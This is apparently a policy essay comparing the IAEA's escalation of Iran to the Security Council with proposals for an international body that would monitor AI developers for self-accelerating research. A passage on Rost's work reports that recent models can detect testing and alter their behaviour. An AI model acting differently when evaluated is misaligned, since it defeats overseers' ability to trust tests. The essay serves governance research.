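| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Repeated its demands and raised the prospect of a comprehensive report |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found noncompliance and postponed the report to the Council |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Asked about the enriched uranium and the bombed sites |
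| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Recalled the finding and demanded inventories and access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Council |

Support grew after the strikes, although the Board's membership changes every year, so the totals don't cover exactly the same governments. Russia and China opposed all these resolutions. In February 2006, after months of bargaining, both had voted to report Iran, and the Council passed its first binding demand within six months.

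The sponsors' statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), described reporting as a "mandatory obligation" of the Board under the Statute and listed each time the Board had put it off since June 2025, most recently three months earlier. The sponsors argued that patience had not improved cooperation, and they called the resolution "technical and balanced". The same four governments had drafted the 2025 text that postponed the report, so they evidently think the duty allows a delay of almost 15 months. But because the Board could defer reporting five times, the obligation looks much like the discretion that the Agency's lawyers described in 2003.

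Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool". He said that Iran had not suspended its safeguards obligations but that attacks and threats made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that there was any noncompliance to report, saying that the attacks had caused what the Board called violations. He pointed out that about a third of the Board had not supported the text. Iran, Russia and China argued in a joint statement that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

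Baghaei's argument does not fit the chronology, since the finding concerned Iran's conduct between 2019 and the spring of 2025. Najafi's argument is stronger when applied to the unverified uranium, because American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes that week and the Agency had withdrawn its own staff for safety in 2025. But danger at Fordow does not explain why Iran kept inspectors out of undamaged plants or did not send the Agency a written inventory. The claim that the report had no legal basis is weak, because the Statute provides for this step and does not make it depend on resolution 2231.

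Murphy and other reporters expected little to follow in New York. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, calling the resolution "an exercise in futility". The Board's 2006 report had opened the way to UN sanctions, but by 2026 snapback had already restored them, and Russia and China were refusing to apply them. The new report could put the Board's judgment formally on record, which has some value if the finding is to matter in the next case, but the Council's members could agree on little to add.

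### What the Security Council has done since

Russia and China vetoed an American-backed attempt to revive the panel of experts on Iran sanctions. The General Assembly met on 1 October to discuss the veto, as it now does whenever a permanent member uses one.

The Council took up Iran's programme on 27 October. Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Members first voted on the agenda, a procedural question that cannot be vetoed, and adopted it by 11 to 2, with Russia and China opposed and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The Council had divided the same way over meetings on Iran in March and on 9 June, as the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* shows for June. The Board's report had therefore changed no member's vote on whether to discuss the subject.

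At the June meeting, Liberia's representative complained that the Council had "allowed competing legal interpretations to displace collective responsibility", and proposed stop-gap measures. In October Grossi told members that inspectors had been ready to return for many months and that Iran was legally obliged to give them access (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). Iran's delegation responded by criticising western members for their silence over the American and Israeli attacks. The Council appears not to have adopted any resolution in response to the Board's report.

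Iran has not visibly carried out the retaliation it threatened two days before the vote. It warned in 2025 that it might leave the NPT if the Board reported it, but it does not appear to have left. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The report probably did little to reduce inspectors' access because they had so little left.

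### What inspectors can no longer verify

Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the Agency's measure, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it doesn't know how much of the rest survived or where it is.

Safeguards on material like this depend on what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. They measure the uranium once, then use seals, cameras and repeated visits to show that nobody has moved or replaced it. If that record breaks, the measurement shows only what Iran had when it was taken. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint statement to the Board on 19 November 2026, in which the four western governments noted that the record had been broken for a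 year and a half. Grossi was also unable to draw the Agency's annual conclusion for 2025 about the uranium that Iran had previously declared.

In his confidential report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that without Iran's cooperation the Agency could not rule out a diversion of declared material, according to the Hürriyet Daily News. This gap is more serious than the one in the original inquiry. In 2025 inspectors were asking about particles and some unaccounted uranium from work done decades ago, but they could still count the highly enriched stock, which they have now lost track of as well.

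Iran declared an enrichment plant on the day of the 2025 finding. Diplomats believe that it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which was among the targets in June 2025. The Agency did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to the report seen by Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Nothing published shows that a working plant exists there, but one could raise 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade with relatively little further effort.

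Between the September and November Board meetings, inspectors worked only at the Bushehr power reactor, which the strikes had not damaged. Iran's atomic energy organisation was helping to bring in equipment to check spent fuel there before it goes into dry storage, probably early in 2027. In his November report, Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and suggested "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return gradually. The western governments told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented access and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

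If inspectors returned, they would need time to restore the record. They would have to find and measure whatever remains, some of it possibly under rubble, and compare the total with 440.9 kilograms. Any shortfall could mean that the bombing destroyed the material or that Iran had moved it, and the Agency would need records and explanations from Iran to tell which.

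## Proposals for an international AI body, and who holds evidence of accelerating AI research today

### What AI research acceleration is, and how anyone would notice it

Nuclear inspectors can start from physical evidence, such as samples of plutonium or uranium, but AI research leaves few comparable traces outside the company that does it. Staff at a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic think of ways to train better models, write the code, run experiments on large clusters of chips and interpret the results. AI systems now do part of this work. AI research acceleration means that these systems speed up the work, so the next, better system arrives sooner.

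Research becomes self-accelerating if each gain also speeds up the next one. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and that model makes its research 50 per cent faster. If the next model takes the same amount of research, it will arrive in 8 months. If it takes twice as much, because the company has used up the easy ideas, it will arrive in 16 months. A company could therefore see a large speed-up without a feedback loop that sustains itself. Computing capacity is another limit, since a model can write the code for a hundred experiments that then have to wait for computers to run them. In September 2026, Cunningham and others examined whether such feedback loops sustain themselves.

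One possible measure is the share of research that models lead. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

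A second measure, how much AI speeds up a company's research, points the other way. In its September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of pace. The two results are compatible, because a model can lead many projects while the slowest steps still limit the overall pace. There could also have been a smaller but important speed-up. To measure it, a company must estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI, and it has no comparable company without AI to check the estimate against.

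Researchers can also measure the length of tasks that a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model finishes half the time. Its 2026 page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that its current tasks give unreliable results beyond that length. Outsiders with access to a model can take this measurement, but it shows what the model can do alone on a test, not how much faster a laboratory is working.

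In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Companies have reasons to overstate or understate such figures, since rapid progress may please investors but not regulators.

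### The "IAEA for AI", from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed an international oversight body like the IAEA. Academics, governments, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres made similar suggestions that year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that these suggestions had no substantive proposal behind them at the time. The idea still became a standard reference. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

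The proposals that followed describe monitoring in much more detail than escalation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other international security arrangements. One is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has stronger inspection powers. A member can demand a challenge inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The OPCW can also suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or take the case to the Security Council.

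These powers did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the convention that bans them. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Council. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask, but do not answer, how far an AI body should depend on the Council, how far it should depend on individual governments, and what it should be able to do alone. Relying on the Council would be awkward because the United States and China, which they identify as the two leading AI powers, both have a veto.

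Belfield proposes enforcing international AI standards by withholding chips. He describes four institutions: national regulation of the largest training runs, an International AI Agency to set and monitor common standards, a Secure Chips Agreement among exporting states, and an American-led partnership to build frontier models. Members of the chips agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless it complied with the agency's standards, though they could reconsider if the state came back into compliance. Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within months or years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

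In this design, exporting governments act on the agency's judgment, and no Security Council vote is needed. It would work best against countries that import chips. The chip supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and they seem unlikely to cut off the United States, where several leading developers work. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

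Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would rely even less on judgment after the event. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above an agreed amount of computing. Chips would have built-in limits, and registries would track them. Export controls and production quotas would restrict supply. Enforcement would mostly mean preventing violations, with audits, fines and seizures for those that still occurred.

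Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes the closest copy of the Board's procedure in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Chips would generate signed records of how much computing a developer used, and a multilateral body would check them. A first breach would bring mandatory correction and closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the body would suspend the developer's certification, restricting its connection to other certified systems. Serious or repeated violations would go to a "multilateral enforcement body", which would play the role that the Security Council plays for the IAEA. Participating states might then impose export controls or deny access to shared computing.

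Gomes does not name the higher body, and he recognises that any penalties would depend on states. His triggers for this step include computing patterns that do not fit the declared work, credible reports from third parties, missing records, and training runs above an agreed threshold. A developer's research could begin to accelerate itself without setting off any of these triggers, so an international body could know about the acceleration and have no breach to refer.

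By the autumn of 2026, governments were discussing international AI rules much more often but had not agreed on an institution. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists leaders' proposals at the UN General Assembly in September. Türkiye wanted a convention, Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Britain wanted global principles. More than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that suggested exploring whether the world needs a new AI institution. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development".

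That month Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments should govern AI as they have governed other global risks. The heads of major AI firms also appealed to the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Slashdot (*OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026). At a later summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

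### Objections to the comparison

Critics of an IAEA for AI often argue that governments do not agree on the danger. In the 1950s governments had the example of Hiroshima, and AI has produced nothing similar. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply evidence on the points still in dispute. The nuclear history that Hatz reviews suggests that shared alarm may not be enough to produce an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT came only after both powers had become vulnerable to each other's weapons.

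Belfield answers another objection, that software is intangible while inspectors can weigh uranium, by pointing to the physical resources the largest training runs need. He expects such a run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips, and many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

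Belfield's answer is good for finding large training runs but much weaker for finding accelerating research. Some of the monitoring he describes would show only whether a chip is in use, not what work it is doing, so a data centre where AI systems were redesigning their successors would look like any other busy data centre. He also says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms reduced the need for computing, and faster AI research would help produce such algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues face the same problem with their computing limit and suggest that experts regularly revise it.

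In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland identifies a deeper difference between nuclear inspection and AI testing. He points out that a test can reveal an ability in an AI model but cannot prove that the model lacks it. Unlike plutonium, recent models can also detect when someone is testing them, with accuracy of up to 80 per cent in research he cites, and adjust their behaviour.

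The IAEA also does not have to prove that no diversion occurred, since its Board may report that the Agency cannot rule it out. This only partly answers Rost's point, because no AI inspector could rule out hidden abilities in any advanced model, and a standard that every developer fails would not identify violators. Rost's point applies less to the speed of research, which also shows in staff records, experiment logs and project completion dates. Auditors could check these as they check accounts, without relying on the model's answers. But the point applies fully if the company uses its own models to decide who led each project, as Anthropic did for its index.

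Some critics say the IAEA has failed, but Belfield argues that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for noncompliance. The cases since 1991 partly support both views, because the Agency missed Iraq's hidden programme but caught North Korea's false declaration. An AI body whose last step was a report to the Security Council would, like the IAEA, depend on governments agreeing on what to do next.

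The objection that an international AI body would be too slow is harder to answer. The IAEA Board took three and a half years after the public accusation about Natanz to first report Iran to the Security Council, while Anthropic's index rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or even decades to build. Hatz notes this objection and others, including the large role of private companies. She does not claim that the IAEA offers a template, and she thinks nuclear history is useful partly because it shows what would not work for AI.

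Regroup Playbook proposes aviation as the model instead, because AI, like flying, is already part of ordinary life, whereas governments tightly controlled nuclear technology from the start. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues had similarly proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as international aviation does, and leave governments to supervise companies. This approach seems right for most uses of AI. But self-accelerating research is limited for now to a few companies with huge computing budgets, and an inspector inside their laboratories would learn more than one who checked only the national regulator.

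### Who could hold the evidence now

AI developers hold nearly all the evidence of accelerating AI research. Several other bodies see part of it or could, but none has both a legal right to inspect and a duty to report internationally, as the IAEA does.

| Possible holder | How evidence reaches it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Companies share models and information voluntarily | Cannot compel disclosure or block a release |
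| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Testing inside the Commerce Department | No federal law requires companies to report dangerous capabilities |
| Chinese regulators | Mandatory safety tests | Several agencies divide the work |
| US state regulators | Incident reports under state law | Reporting duties cover incidents |
| Embedded evaluators | Access inside the company, by its consent | Depend on the developer for access |
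| Auditors under the White House accord | Review by an outside auditor | The accord is voluntary |
| US–China channel | Alerts from one government to the other | Still in development in November 2026 |

The British institute, founded in 2023, has published reports on what advanced models can do. According to Rost, as of early 2026 a company could stop cooperating at any time, and no rule required the institute to tell Parliament or the public when a company refused access. The institute belongs to an international network of similar institutes, which Belfield hoped would exchange information such as a company's plan to start training on a given date. Such exchanges would be the nearest thing to a confidential international file on AI developers. But the United States has since withdrawn from joint testing commitments, and Rost describes the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal.

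Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that companies in the United States have no specific federal duty to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. They put the federal testing centre's annual budget at 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has broad authority over its companies, and its internet regulator recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But China has no specialised central body for AI safety, so the relevant knowledge may be spread across several ministries.

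California's SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models, but Rost notes that the law gives the state no authority over whether a company may release one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A speed-up in research may not count as an incident, because it can happen without anything going wrong. The European Union has stronger powers, including banning systems that break its AI Act from the market. But these powers mainly concern products, and research could accelerate a great deal inside a company before any product resulted.

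Evaluators embedded in AI companies might see evidence of acceleration sooner. Amodei called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit them, according to the news agency ANI. Regroup Playbook reports that companies have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff. Such an evaluator could compare a published index with the work behind it, which no government institute seems able to require. But the company grants the access, and presumably also sets the rules on what the evaluator may disclose. An IAEA inspector also works under strict secrecy, but has a Director General and a Board to report to.

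President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Lee and Hedlin, it commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to receive incident reports, but it is not a regulator, and others would have to turn its recommendations into rules.

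Employees also hold evidence. The Soviet Union employed more than 50,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme that went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that other governments learned the programme's scale from scientists who defected, the first in 1989.

In September, the United States and China announced a way to warn each other, though their summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet again by November.

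In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development and as covering each country's own models.

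Each government would therefore decide whether to report its own companies, and would need to learn of the problem first. Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government would learn of it, because companies in neither country currently provide the information such a channel needs. Such a channel can also stop working. Under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, a joint commission handled disputes in private and by consensus. It stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

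None of these holders appears to have a duty to report a finding to an international body, or a procedure for doing so. The United Nations has bodies that could discuss such a finding. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither task requires access to a developer's confidential records.

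A government that learned something alarming from its testing institute could still act on its own, because the UN Charter allows any member to bring a situation that may endanger international peace to the Security Council's attention. It would first have to decide whether to reveal information that a company, possibly a domestic one, had shared in confidence.

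## What escalation would look like if AI research began to accelerate itself

Suppose that an international body has inspectors inside the leading AI companies and keeps what they learn confidential. At one company, the inspectors learn from project logs that the usual time from a research question to a tested answer has halved in six months and is still falling. The body has to decide whom to tell. The company has broken no rule, its rivals would like to know how it sped up its research, and its government has a veto in the Security Council.

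No body is in this position today, so any answer must draw on the nuclear cases and published proposals. But the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke there, amid warnings that such systems could soon improve themselves (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

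Under the IAEA's procedure, the holder would question the developer, tell its director, convene its board, make a finding and report it to the Council. The early steps carry over to AI fairly well, but problems begin at the finding.

### Questioning the developer

An IAEA inspector who finds a mismatch starts by asking the plant's operator about it, and many mismatches turn out to be innocent. The holder would have good reason to ask the company first, too. Its research might have sped up because it bought more chips, hired more people, or split its work into smaller projects that finish sooner. Inspectors could check these explanations against chip deliveries, electricity use and payroll, much as the IAEA compared North Korea's plutonium with its waste. If the pace had doubled while chips and staff barely changed, the most likely cause would be that AI systems were doing more of the research.

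Even a doubling of the pace of research would not show that the research was accelerating itself, because a single very good coding model could cause a one-time doubling. Inspectors would have to watch several models arrive before they could tell a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration. By then much of the acceleration would already have happened, so the holder would have to escalate on incomplete evidence.

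The IAEA faced a milder version of this problem in North Korea. By Findlay's account, the first gap inspectors found was 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams that the Agency technically counts as a discrepancy. The inspector Olli Heinonen wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because he strongly suspected there was more and the North Koreans had not been forthcoming. After considerable debate, the staff did so. If the holder's rules let it act only when the pace crossed a fixed threshold, its staff could not make that kind of judgment.

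Asking a company about its logs also warns it that inspectors are interested. Syria razed the ruins of its suspected reactor before inspectors arrived. An AI company could hide evidence with much less effort by changing what it counts as a project, which would make its research look slower in the next set of logs. Inspectors should therefore copy the logs before they ask about them.

### From the director to the board

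The holder's director would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough to take to governments. The IAEA's safeguards department has occasionally used a "red team", a second group of staff who try to find fault with a conclusion. An AI body would need a red team more than the IAEA does. Rost points out that a nuclear inspector does not have to be as capable as the thing inspected, since anyone with the right instrument can measure uranium. Judging a company's research pace means deciding whether this year's projects are as hard as last year's, and two competent people could disagree about that.

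The director could also try to settle the matter privately, as IAEA directors usually have. The harm from the delay would depend on what the company did in the meantime. Iran kept its enrichment work largely frozen for about nine months after the Paris Agreement of November 2004, so the Board lost little by waiting. The closest equivalent would be a pause in the research that AI systems lead while inspectors check the figures. If the company refused, its models would keep improving throughout the talks. The director should ask for a pause at the start and treat a refusal as a reason to go to the board.

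A board can meet quickly. In March 1993 the IAEA's governors met six days after North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. If an AI body filled its seats the way the IAEA's Board does, the United States and China would always be members, and the other governors could outvote either or both.

Staff would probably brief the governors orally before writing anything down. The IAEA does this partly to share material it would rather not put in writing, and partly to learn how far governors are willing to go. Both reasons would apply here, and a written account of why research had sped up might contain the company's most valuable secrets. The company would also need a chance to respond. States under investigation can speak at IAEA Board meetings, but a company has no seat in an intergovernmental body and would have to rely on its government or a special invitation.

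### A finding without a breach

The IAEA's main reporting duty, in Article XII.C of its Statute, applies to noncompliance, and a state can fail to comply only with something it has agreed to. No treaty limits how fast a company may do AI research. The companies' own safety policies do not fill the gap, since a METR comparison that Rost cited found that they vary substantially and share no threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems when he addressed the Council on 24 November 2026 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

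A treaty could create a baseline by capping the pace of research, but the cap would be hard to write because a company with one very good idea might break it by accident. A duty to declare would be easier to defend. The developer would have to tell the holder within a set time if its research sped up by more than an agreed amount, and would be in breach if it didn't. Nuclear safeguards already work roughly like this, because a state may enrich uranium but may not hide it. Such a duty would catch a dishonest company, but the company in the hypothetical case kept honest logs and let inspectors read them, so the board might still have no breach to report.

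Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which separately requires the Agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence, fits the case better because it does not depend on noncompliance. Findlay thinks its drafters had in mind threats to peace that might not involve a breach by any state, such as a breakdown of the safeguards system itself. An AI body with a similar clause could say that it was accusing nobody. The IAEA set a precedent for reporting without blame in 1981, over the two reactors in India and Pakistan, but the Director General took that matter only to the Board, not to the Council.

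The board would still have to explain why a company's research pace was a matter for the Council. France, which called the September meeting, argued that AI makes expertise that could serve harmful ends more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. By that reasoning, AI is within the Council's purview. But France was describing what AI systems help people do, not how fast companies develop them. If research pace doubled, the board would have to argue that this would soon produce systems with dangerous abilities, before anyone had seen one. Some governors would call this speculation. Others could answer that the IAEA Board also judged a future danger in September 2005, when it said that Iran's concealment had destroyed confidence in its peaceful purposes.

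Iran's concealment was a breach, though, and the Board found noncompliance in the same resolution that invoked Article III.B.4. It again used the article alongside a finding of noncompliance in 2025, so it has little experience of using the article alone. In the nuclear cases, a list of undeclared materials could still persuade a governor who disliked a state's accusers, whereas in the AI case that governor would be voting on a forecast.

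### The government in between

IAEA agreements bind governments, which have to control whatever happens in their laboratories. When South Korea said it had not known about or authorised its scientists' enrichment experiments, the IAEA still treated them as the state's responsibility. An AI body would probably have to do the same and address its finding to the government of the country where the developer is based.

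That government might be unable to answer, because American companies have no specific federal duty to report dangerous capabilities, and officials in Washington could truthfully say they had no right to the records the board asked about. Officials might also be pleased by the news if they saw AI as a contest with a rival state and their own company's faster research as an advantage. Nuclear safeguards have never had to deal with a breakthrough that a private firm made legally and its government welcomed.

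The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have taken different public positions. At the September meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed letting talks between governments turn into "global governance" of AI (Center on International Cooperation). China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). China's position sounds more favourable to an inspecting body, but it is not an offer to admit inspectors. Renata Dwan and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, have pointed out that neither country supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*).

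The United States and China might each join a body that inspected the other's laboratories, but each would have to accept the same inspections at home. They might do so if both feared being surprised by the other more than being inspected. Such a bargain is possible, since the two countries have already agreed to develop a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. But the holder in the hypothetical case could exist only if they had gone much further.

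### A report to a Council that includes the accused

None of the eight states that IAEA staff have brought before the Board for safeguards violations had a veto in the Security Council. Some were protected by a state that did, as Syria was by Russia, but protectors can change their minds. Russia and China abstained when the Board voted on Iran in September 2005, then voted to report it five months later, after long bargaining. If a report concerned an American or Chinese developer, the developer's own government could veto any binding measure and would have little reason to trade that vote away.

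The Council decides its agenda by a procedural vote, which the veto does not cover, so nine members could insist on hearing the holder's director. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain on resolutions for settling it peacefully, though members seldom insist on this, and the rule does not apply to sanctions or force under Chapter VII. In practice, the Council could discuss the report but could adopt a resolution only if the home government allowed it. A resolution might help a government that wanted to restrain its own company but needed some assurance that the rival power would do the same.

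It would also be difficult to give governments convincing evidence without revealing research methods. In the nuclear cases, the IAEA protected plant designs but reported quantities and places, which gave governments enough to judge. A report on research pace could give the size of the speed-up, the period it covered and the explanations inspectors had ruled out, while leaving out the methods. Governments that distrusted the holder would want the methods too. North Korea's ambassador called the satellite pictures fake in 1993, and a doubtful government would find it even easier to dismiss a percentage calculated from secret logs.

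The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. They expect governments to accept more openness about AI if those governments think the risks are greater. If so, the holder would have the most trouble getting its report past governments early on, before the danger was obvious, when the report would be most useful.

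### How much could change during the delay

The IAEA's steps from evidence to a report have taken anywhere from weeks to years. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete, and Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The table shows how much it would grow during three of the IAEA's delays if it kept doubling at that rate, and if it slowed to doubling every seven months.

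| Delay | Approximate length | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, from the expulsion of inspectors to the report of February 2003 | 7 weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Iran, from the finding of June 2025 to the report of September 2026 | 15 months | 13-fold | 4-fold |
| Iran, from the public accusation of August 2002 to the report of February 2006 | 42 months | 1,450-fold | 64-fold |

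If AI systems could complete 16-hour tasks at the start of the 15 months, the faster doubling would bring them to tasks of about 215 hours by the end, or more than five working weeks. After 42 months the figure would be about 23,000 hours, or over eleven years of one person's work. No one has tests anywhere near that long, and a trend rarely continues unchanged through ten doublings. The 1,450-fold figure is best read as a sign that a forecast over 42 months would be worth very little.

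Task length is also a different measure from research speed, so the company's overall pace might rise by much less than 13-fold. It could rise by more if faster research shortened the doubling time itself, which is what the holder would worry about in the hypothetical case.

The three delays also measure different things. The seven weeks began when North Korea ordered the inspectors out, an open act that left governors with few facts to dispute. The 42 months began with an accusation that inspectors had to investigate from the start. The case of an AI company whose logs showed a rising pace would be more like the North Korean case of 1992, in which about nine months passed between the first mismatched samples and the report. At the faster rate, task length would grow almost fivefold in nine months.

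Inspection and argument took up part of these delays, but governments also waited on purpose, to let talks with Iran proceed or to win the votes of Russia and China. In 2025 and 2026 the Board put off the report five times after it had made its finding. Better measuring tools would therefore shorten only some of the delay. Governments waited partly because they believed the situation would be much the same three months later, and an AI body could not count on that.

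### What a report could provoke

The holder might lose access to evidence if it makes a report. Iran ended the wider inspections within two days of the Board's vote in 2006, but inspectors kept their access to declared material because the safeguards agreement stayed in force. An AI company that admitted evaluators voluntarily could end all access at once without breaking any agreement. Other companies might then show the holder less or record less about their own research. The IAEA Board has avoided some penalties for fear that the accused state would leave. A holder would have a similar reason for caution unless national law or a treaty guaranteed it a minimum of access even during a dispute.

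The report might also speed up the competition. Governments that read a finding against Iran learned of a breach, but nothing about how to enrich uranium that they could not already learn elsewhere. Competitors that read that a company had doubled its research pace would learn that it could be done, and could search for the method with more confidence. Rival governments might respond with money and chips. Guterres told the Council on 24 November that an "uncontrolled race" over AI, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, was already a risk to peace (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*).

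On the other hand, governments that hear only rumours may assume the worst. If intelligence agencies suspected a tenfold acceleration, a credible report that the pace had only doubled might reassure them. AI companies already publish similar information. Anthropic releases an index of the work its models lead, and OpenAI has announced an automated research intern. The IAEA can sometimes rely on publicity to restrain a government because its findings shame the state. The holder could not rely on publicity to restrain a company, because an international body's confirmation that the company's research had doubled in pace could please its investors.

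Theft is a more specific danger. Inspectors can weigh Iran's uranium and tell if some is missing, but someone who copies a trained model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, leaves the original in place. A report that named the company and described its latest model would show spies where to look, and reports to governments leak. Grossi complained in 2025 that Iran had obtained highly confidential Agency documents. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep models, methods and locations out of any written report, whoever receives it.

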